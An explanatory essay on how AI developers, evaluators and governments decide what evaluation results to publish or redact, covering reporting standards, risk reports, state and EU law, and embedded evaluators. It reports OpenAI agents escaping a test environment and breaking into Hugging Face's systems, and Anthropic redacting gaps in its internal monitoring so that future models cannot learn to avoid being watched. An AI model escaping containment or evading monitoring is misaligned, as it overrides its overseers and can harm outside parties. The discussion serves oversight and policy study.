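Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. Their framework doesn't cover what readers infer from a withheld result, but this principle applies there too. A developer deciding whether to redact one result should consider its rule for all results, because readers interpret each redaction in light of that rule.

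Withholding results can also leave defenders unprepared. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview's cyber results secret, rivals might have taken a little longer to match them, but companies outside its program would have lost most of their warning.

Defenders are less likely than rivals to learn anything from a withheld result. An AI developer has staff who read competitors' system cards and would notice a missing cyber score, but a hospital's IT department probably doesn't.

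## What rules decide which results are published?

A developer needs to adopt its redaction rule before it sees the results if it wants readers to learn nothing from a redaction. No single authority sets such rules. An industry body, a group of researchers, several governments and the developers themselves have all written some. The hardest details to rule on are those that would help a skeptical scientist and an imitator equally.

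### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers by who may see them. Eight of the 18 can move to another tier depending on the result:

| Who may see it | Information that normally stays in this tier | Information that may move, depending on the result |
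|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | Research question, field of science, broad methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, profile of any human participants, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| **Trusted networks** | In-depth methods | Full threat models (who might cause harm, and how), detailed analysis, how testers enhanced the model |
| **The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies** | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

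Trusted networks can include government agencies, researchers, suppliers and other AI developers. The middle tier therefore keeps information from attackers and the public, but not from rivals inside the network. It also excludes a startup that nobody has vouched for and an academic who wants to check a developer's methods.

An evaluation result matters most when a model crosses a danger threshold, but the developer may then publish little more than an overall level of risk. When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability (an "inability" claim), some experts want the developer to publish more than usual to support it.

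It makes sense to publish more detail when a test finds no dangerous ability. A developer benefits if people believe its model is harmless, so readers need evidence for that claim, and the details are less useful to an attacker. The drawback is that readers can then take a report with unusually little detail as a sign of a bad result.

### The advice on vulnerable models

The Frontier Model Forum wants reports to name the models tested, but without drawing "undue attention" to especially vulnerable ones. Its example is a model that is good at producing harmful information and has inadequate safeguards.

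However, the brief says that testers should name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. People who want to misuse a model can only choose among those they can get, so this exception covers almost every model that a published warning could lead them to.

A later passage, however, advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks, and it makes no exception for released models. A tester who finds such a weakness in a popular chatbot therefore gets conflicting advice. The most natural way to reconcile the two passages is to name the model as one of those tested but withhold the weakness until the developer has fixed it.

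Details of how to exploit a weakness stay in the private tier until the developer patches it or a set period passes, such as 12 months. A time limit works poorly for open-weight models because nobody can patch the downloaded copies. But better open-weight models will probably have appeared by the time the limit expires, so an attacker may have little use for the old one.

When testers don't name the models they found vulnerable, people who want to misuse a model don't get a shortlist of ones to try, though they can often manage without it. Rival developers lose little except a selling point. Withholding the names mainly harms buyers, who may build a product on a model that testers already know is unsafe.

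### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in a system card, based on what a reader needs to check a developer's claim. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people or other models scored, and what the developer concluded. The developer should also predict how its models will perform in the near future and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

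The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a bad test if it describes the test well enough for readers to see that it's bad. The information has to be in the system card itself, and a developer gets no credit for facts that readers would have to look up in another paper.

Developers can withhold hazardous or proprietary details without losing points, but they must say that they have shown the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. That party then provides a statement for the system card, such as that the testers used rigorous methods. Attackers get no more dangerous detail than under the Forum's tiers, while honest readers at least learn that something is missing and that an outsider has examined it. The value of the statement depends on how independent and competent the outsider is.

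### How three system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three reports predate STREAM, so their scores reflect common practice rather than a failure to follow the standard.

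OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice of all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. None of the three reports even partly met the other 7.

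Concern about attackers can't explain some of the gaps in published results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Google models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers, they found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Omitting the experts' scores kept no information from attackers, because those scores were already public, but it hid from ordinary readers how strong the model was.

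The choice of test format can mislead readers too. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later published a recommended version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been unable to measure the improvement. OpenAI said which format it had used, but it could have warned readers by briefly explaining how the format could affect the result.

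### Elicitation details and example questions

The two approaches differ most clearly on elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum reserves the details for trusted networks because they could help malicious actors get more out of a model. It acknowledges that many experts want them public but says there wasn't enough consensus. It suggests that developers could still publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

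McCaslin and colleagues want the public to see much more. At a minimum, a report should cover how testers prompted the model, how they chose among its answers, and what tools and scaffold they gave it. For full credit, it should describe all this in detail and include the time and token limits and, if possible, example prompts.

An invented example in STREAM shows the difference. Six researchers work for eight weeks, generate five responses to each question and keep the best one. They allow 16,384 tokens per response, give the model access to scientific databases and break complex tasks into steps. A developer that followed the Forum's advice could publish that the work took eight weeks and that the model had tools. It would probably share the rest only with trusted networks.

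How a test is run can change a score several-fold. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind first gave a model's score on a test of AI research as about 0.15, then later recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing several attempts. Other researchers redid some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%.

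The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65%

A report that gives only the 10% figure may badly understate what a patient user could achieve.

Developers could publish the number of attempts, time limits and token limits they used to elicit a model's capabilities, and show sensitive prompts only to an outside checker. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts, since anyone who fails once will think of trying again. But a prompt that reliably draws expert advice on viruses out of a model is dangerous, because an attacker could use it unchanged. A rival could also adapt it for its own tests.

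The two approaches mostly agree on example questions. Both ask for an example from each benchmark and let developers remove hazardous details, such as the name of a virus. STREAM also asks for a sample answer and a statement of whether the question is typical. The Forum's brief calls for withholding an example from the public if the example specifies hazardous information.

None of the three system cards included an example, although OpenAI had published a partly redacted one in 2024. Reed and colleagues cite a private 33-question benchmark in the Claude Opus 4 report that tests knowledge of biological weapons. From the description alone, readers can't tell whether the questions require simple facts or complicated planning.

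A developer might worry that a published question would end up in training data. It could then drop that question from future tests, which would shrink a 33-question benchmark by 3%. Publishing a redacted example gives attackers very little, so it is one of the lowest-risk ways to help honest readers.

### Can a reader check a safety claim?

Stein-Perlman reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used test results to argue that their models were not too dangerous. He concluded that the companies usually didn't explain why the results supported the argument.

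OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, although o3 did well on one of its four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but it mostly didn't explain what its thresholds for individual tests meant or which tests led to that conclusion. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to be reassuring, but the company didn't say what scores would have worried it.

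A high score on a written test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial that Musheno cites suggests. OpenAI may therefore have been right about o3, but its readers had no way to tell. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know:

- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, preferably decided before the test
- how people with a stated level of expertise did on the same test
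- which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were active
- how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, including the number of attempts
- how much the score varies from one run to the next

Two of STREAM's invented examples can be combined into one case. A developer announces in advance that a score below 60%, the level of students with some scientific training, would rule out expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. If its model then scores 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, the claim that the model lacks this skill looks sound.

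The developer then adds a better scaffold, raises the resource limits and keeps the best of five answers. The score rises to 63.7%, with an interval of 58.9% to 68.5%, so the result no longer rules out the skill. Someone who saw only the 47.3% score would have accepted a claim that the developer's own evidence didn't support.

None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined specified what combination of evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest, with thresholds for individual tests. A developer can have good reasons to avoid a rigid formula while the science is still developing, but it could publish a provisional one. This would not help attackers and would help rivals very little, so omitting it mainly protects the developer from having to explain itself later.

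These criticisms concern reports from 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that system cards were becoming more detailed, though they studied only three. The problem also changes as models improve. Once a developer admits that a model may be dangerous, readers want to know whether the safeguards work, and detailed evidence about safeguards is more useful to attackers than a low score on a biology test.

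### What Anthropic removed from its 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether the model might tamper with the systems or decisions of an organization that uses it. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because it expected them to "directly increase misuse-related risk", and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

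Anthropic let its technical employees, including an internal team that stress-tests such reports, see the removed text. It also offered the text to some outside reviewers and asked everyone who reviewed the report whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR, an outside reviewer, drew on an unredacted version of the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which includes a synopsis of the redactions. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR published two versions of the review, with an appendix on how they differ.

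A reader who can't see the redacted passages can therefore rely on METR's judgment of them. This is much better than relying on Anthropic alone, but METR can't tell the public everything it saw without undoing the redaction.

The contents list of Anthropic's broader *Risk Report*, published later in February, includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The entry comes just before an appendix on the security of the model's weights, but it doesn't give the redacted appendix's subject. This gives attackers no hint about the subject, but it also leaves honest readers unable to judge whether the missing appendix matters to the report's conclusions.

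The public version also lacks five passages that METR saw when it reviewed the report's treatment of automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had given METR a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions. Marking these places doesn't weaken security, and it lets readers see which conclusions they can't check for themselves.

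Anthropic had revised its policy by August, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes. Webull, a brokerage site that carried a news item on the report, says that Anthropic must now disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and can split the unredacted material among several outside reviewers. Splitting limits how much any one reviewer could leak, but it could mean that no outsider reads the whole report.

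Anthropic made one August redaction for an unusual purpose, to keep weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of search indexes and training data. It admits that its monitoring of how staff use AI agents has gaps and that there are simple ways to disable it, but it describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. Anthropic is therefore worried partly about its own future models, which might learn from the public report how to avoid being watched. The redaction deprives outsiders of important evidence about whether the monitoring is adequate, but the reason for it is strong.

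Another redaction is harder to defend. Anthropic had Claude review the section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and published the review with the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude criticized Anthropic for removing every detail of an incident Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

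Claude is hardly an independent reviewer of Anthropic, as Claude acknowledges in its review, but here it criticizes the company's decision, and Anthropic called its criticisms fair. An abstract version might describe the kind of thing the model did and how staff discovered it, without naming the system or the people involved. The public doesn't have the details needed to judge whether that would have been safe.

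### What the law lets developers remove

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice. All three limit what developers must publish:

| Rule | What developers publish | What officials receive | Reasons for removing text from the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | From large developers, a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Regular summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws |
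| **New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025** | A safety protocol | On request, the protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy or laws on confidential information |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model reports | Keeping safety and security measures effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |

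SB 53 has the most detailed rules on redaction. A developer that removes text must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, which should discourage developers from citing public safety to hide embarrassing results.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the full text to an official each time they redact something, so a redaction may go unchecked unless a dispute arises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it's unclear what counts as a violation.

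The redaction rule also has a large gap. SB 53 requires *summaries* of risk assessments, and a summary can leave out a result without showing that anything is missing. Suppose a developer runs 12 biology tests and one result is alarming. It must give a reason if it publishes a full report with that result redacted, but it may not need to redact anything if it publishes a two-paragraph summary that discusses the overall risk fairly and never mentions the test. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but a summary can be honest overall and still have too little detail for readers to check it.

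New York's 2025 text focused more on access for officials. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the safety protocol with almost nothing redacted. Developers also had to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but they didn't have to publish those records. This would have kept the sensitive details from attackers and rivals while letting officials check a developer's claims.

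New York later amended the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, to bring it closer to California's. Developers will therefore probably be able to use similar redactions in both states.

The EU Code gives officials the most information. Developers that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The report must explain how the developer assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable, and must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. All three system cards in Reed and colleagues' study left out examples of this kind.

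The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only if it's necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they can remove security-sensitive and commercial information from it. Attackers, rivals and independent researchers all learn little from such a summary, so the researchers have to trust that the AI Office has the staff and expertise to notice a weak argument. An official who receives hundreds of pages could easily miss a problem that a specialist in virology would see at once.

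### When safety and trade secrecy justify the same redaction

Nearly all of these rules cite both safety and commercial secrecy as reasons to withhold information. The Frontier Model Forum lists misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as reasons to keep biology training data private. Anthropic's statement on the Opus 4.6 report cites both misuse and commercial sensitivity, so readers can't tell from it which reason applied to a given omission. SB 53 and the EU Code also accept both reasons.

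The same information can be both a safety risk and a trade secret. A dataset that makes a model much better at biology could help someone planning an attack and would also save a rival months of work. Reed and colleagues suggest that either concern could explain why developers publish so little about elicitation. But a developer has a financial reason to call a trade secret a safety risk, because the public is more likely to forgive withholding information for safety reasons.

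If a passage would help attackers, publishing it could harm people who had no say, and that harm may outweigh any gain in public understanding. If it would only help a rival, the developer bears the loss, while the public may benefit from seeing the evidence. A developer that cites a hidden result as proof that its model is safe should therefore need a much stronger reason for hiding it if the only danger is to its profits.

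If a developer shares the withheld passage with competitors through a trusted network, commercial secrecy can't be its main concern. Some reasons for withholding also expire. The danger from describing a software flaw falls sharply once users have installed the fix, which is why Anthropic could promise to open its hash commitments later. If a developer still withholds the description years afterward, it probably has some other motive.

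Developers could also label every redaction with its reason. An attacker would learn nothing useful from a "commercial" label, and little from a "public safety" label in a report already about biological weapons. An outside reviewer with the full text could check whether the developer had labeled the redactions honestly. Where a passage has both labels, the reviewer could ask the developer to limit the safety redaction to the part that would help an attacker and to justify redacting the rest on commercial grounds alone.

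## Who controls what outside evaluators and governments may publish?

A developer that lets outsiders examine its models has to agree with them on what they may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of autumn 2026 negotiating this with the organizations that assess them. Governments also have to decide what to publish from their own tests, and the United States has been far more open about Chinese models than about American ones.

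### How an evaluator can leak secrets

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices with access to its models, staff and records. Secrets can leak most obviously through the evaluator's published report, but also through what the evaluator remembers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that evaluators on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their review. Some of what they learn may be hard to write down, such as how engineers improve an agent. Evaluators who review several companies could pass such knowledge on without meaning to.

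Courts can also order the disclosure of confidential documents. A US federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order the disclosure of an AI evaluator's records.

Controlling the text of a report does not stop an evaluator from taking a job with a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, similar to the one-year ban that keeps some senior US bank examiners from working for banks they have supervised. They argue that with strict enough rules, evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

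What can leak also depends on how much of the model an evaluator sees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators get | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | They can question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information | They may miss a dangerous ability |
| **AL2** | They also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information | They could work out the model's size and architecture |
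| **AL3** | They have full access, can retrain the model and get comprehensive information | They could learn how to bypass its safeguards or, at worst, steal the model |

A leaked architecture would mainly help rivals, and a way around the safeguards would mainly help attackers. According to the paper, leaks are unlikely, and developers can manage the risk with measures such as temporary accounts and activity logs.

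### What Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies, fearing for their trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

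The Reuters story relies on anonymous sources. Two said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. The companies also worried that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An employee watching them would also see which leads the evaluators were following, and other employees might speak less freely in front of a colleague.

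Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

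Neither reply contradicts the story outright. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. A contract Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A right to redact can be almost as powerful as a veto if "confidential" covers everything that isn't already public.

A developer can also influence a report without redacting anything. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated and stood by their findings. But they said they had changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that what they chose to write and redact reflected a fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. Better publication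 rights wouldn't remove that fear as long as developers can choose whether to let evaluators in.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

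### What the companies have agreed to since

On October 15, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR can question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

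Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, which has the most access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

The evaluators with the least access therefore have the least freedom to publish, although they also have the fewest secrets to reveal. Anthropic told Reuters that it wants time to build a working relationship with new evaluators. Requiring approval is easier to defend for SecureBio, a nonprofit in the first tier, because SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, where a careless detail could help an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents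 evaluators as a substitute for full publication, since they see the sensitive information and share evidence and conclusions about the risks.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

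Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule guards against rumors and careless remarks, but it also gives OpenAI control over some of the most revealing evidence.

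Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff the teams speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) These limits could matter more than redactions, because evaluators can't report evidence they don't know exists.

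Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

On November 5, METR published an assessment based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI itself was a large part of the reason, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

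The nonprofit METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

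Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

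This is unusually direct evidence that a developer withholds evaluation results because it expects rivals to use them, but it doesn't show that rivals would have gone faster. They had already learned from METR's conclusion that AI can speed up research considerably, and Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions suggests that the redacted evidence contains something worth copying.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, needed less secrecy. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. That report was about the risk of AI agents going out of control inside the companies, while the November report was about what makes a company's research faster, which is much closer to a trade secret.

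An evaluator who reads the private version of a report can still correct the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

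METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this but not how Anthropic had sped up its research, so a rival gained very little from the correction.

The November assessment began before the October agreement, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, so the assessment is a poor guide to how the narrower terms will work. But Anthropic could probably have justified many of the same redactions under Amodei's September proposal, which would let a developer redact commercially sensitive information.

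In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the field isn't ready to rely on private judgments like METR's. An accountant can approve a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants largely agree on how to do the calculations. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment. Even METR's staff, who had all seen confidential evidence, disagreed about parts of the November assessment.

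### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what an embedded evaluator could tell the public:

| What the public gets | What readers can check | What rivals and attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates | Only that it happened | Almost nothing |
| A summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Whether the developer has responded to the recommendations | The main weaknesses in outline |
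| A detailed report that adds methods, evidence and reasoning | Whether the evidence supports the findings | More about weaknesses and internal systems |

The second option could do more harm than the first if readers took the existence of a review as proof that the developer was safe. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

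A contract could also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings while the public still learns the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but the developer could also use it to hide unfavorable findings, so Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers can't block publication.

If readers learn that a developer used an exit clause to block a report, they may assume the findings were bad, as they would with a redaction. The clause still keeps the details from attackers, but it protects the developer's reputation only if readers don't know about the blocked report.

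### The confidential White House framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalized its framework for testing these models by the beginning of August but didn't publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that there was still no sign of a publication date. Participation is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Altman has said OpenAI submitted its Astra model.

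The White House didn't respond to CBS News' requests for comment. It may have wanted to keep attackers from learning about weaknesses or to reassure companies that it would protect their secrets.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against secrecy in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He accepts that the government should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but says targeted restrictions would be enough. He sees no reason to hide the testing criteria or the definition of a covered model. If the public can't see the rules, it can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or because its developer had political connections, or whether the government acted against a model for political reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has also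 urged the White House to release the framework.

Londoño's argument is convincing, at least for the criteria. Secrecy mostly keeps them from outside researchers and from smaller developers that might want to meet them. The companies taking part presumably know what the government expects, so they can still prepare for the tests. Keeping the test questions secret makes more sense, because a developer could train its model on published questions.

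### Testing a rival country's models

The US government has been much more open about Chinese models. CAISI, its AI testing center, has publicly reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on cyber tasks.

The difference is partly practical. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so CAISI could download it without asking Zhipu or promising confidentiality. The developer of an unreleased American model can refuse to take part if it doesn't trust the government with the results. But a government that wants its own country to lead in AI also benefits from publishing evidence that foreign models are behind.

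Other researchers can at least run their own tests on the same downloadable models. Zhipu can use CAISI's results to decide what to improve, though it could also find its model's weaknesses on its own. Attackers may learn more from CAISI's praise than from its criticism. CAISI said that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, which is useful to attackers who want a model that no provider can stop them from using.

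### Sharing results between governments

Governments can also share results privately. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* proposes that, before sharing anything with their counterparts abroad, the British and American institutes ask whether it includes proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

By this test, the institutes should share evaluation standards by default, including which models to test and how. The White House is keeping similar information from the public, although sharing it with a few foreign institutes is much less risky than publishing it. The paper advises against sharing results from an unreleased model by default. After release, the institutes would decide case by case.

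The paper warns that leaked results could point rivals or malicious actors toward research they wouldn't otherwise have thought promising. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't describe a case where it happened. A forecast that a future model will be dangerous could also give someone a reason to steal it.

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of ten institutes has a 2% chance of leaking a result in a given year, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

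1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> = 18%

A leak could also make companies less willing to cooperate. If a government can't force a company to hand over information, the company can stop sharing it.

### Who can check a result, and who can exploit it?

The arrangements differ in how many people see the evidence:

| Arrangement | Who can check the result | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI publishes tests of an open-weight model | Anyone able to run the model, if they have suitable tests | Attackers choosing a model, and other developers |
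| METR publishes a redacted report on Anthropic | METR in full, and readers as far as the redactions allow | Rivals, who learn the conclusion but little about the method |
| Apollo publishes a report on OpenAI | Apollo, within the access OpenAI gives it | Rivals and attackers, depending on what OpenAI redacts |
| Institutes share results privately | Officials in several countries | Anyone who gets hold of a leak |
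| The White House keeps its tests confidential | Officials and the developer | The same people, with fewer places for a leak to start |

When a government publishes everything or nothing, the people who can check a result are largely the same people who could exploit it. An embedded evaluator can separate the two groups by having a few people examine the evidence and share only their conclusions with everyone else. But the public then has to trust those few people. The evaluator METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models.

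Readers would have better reason for this trust if the developer gave a second, independent team the same access and that team separately reached the same conclusion, even if the developer published no more of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest using several organizations when one lacks the necessary expertise. But few organizations are qualified to do this work, and a second team would add people who could leak the developer's secrets.
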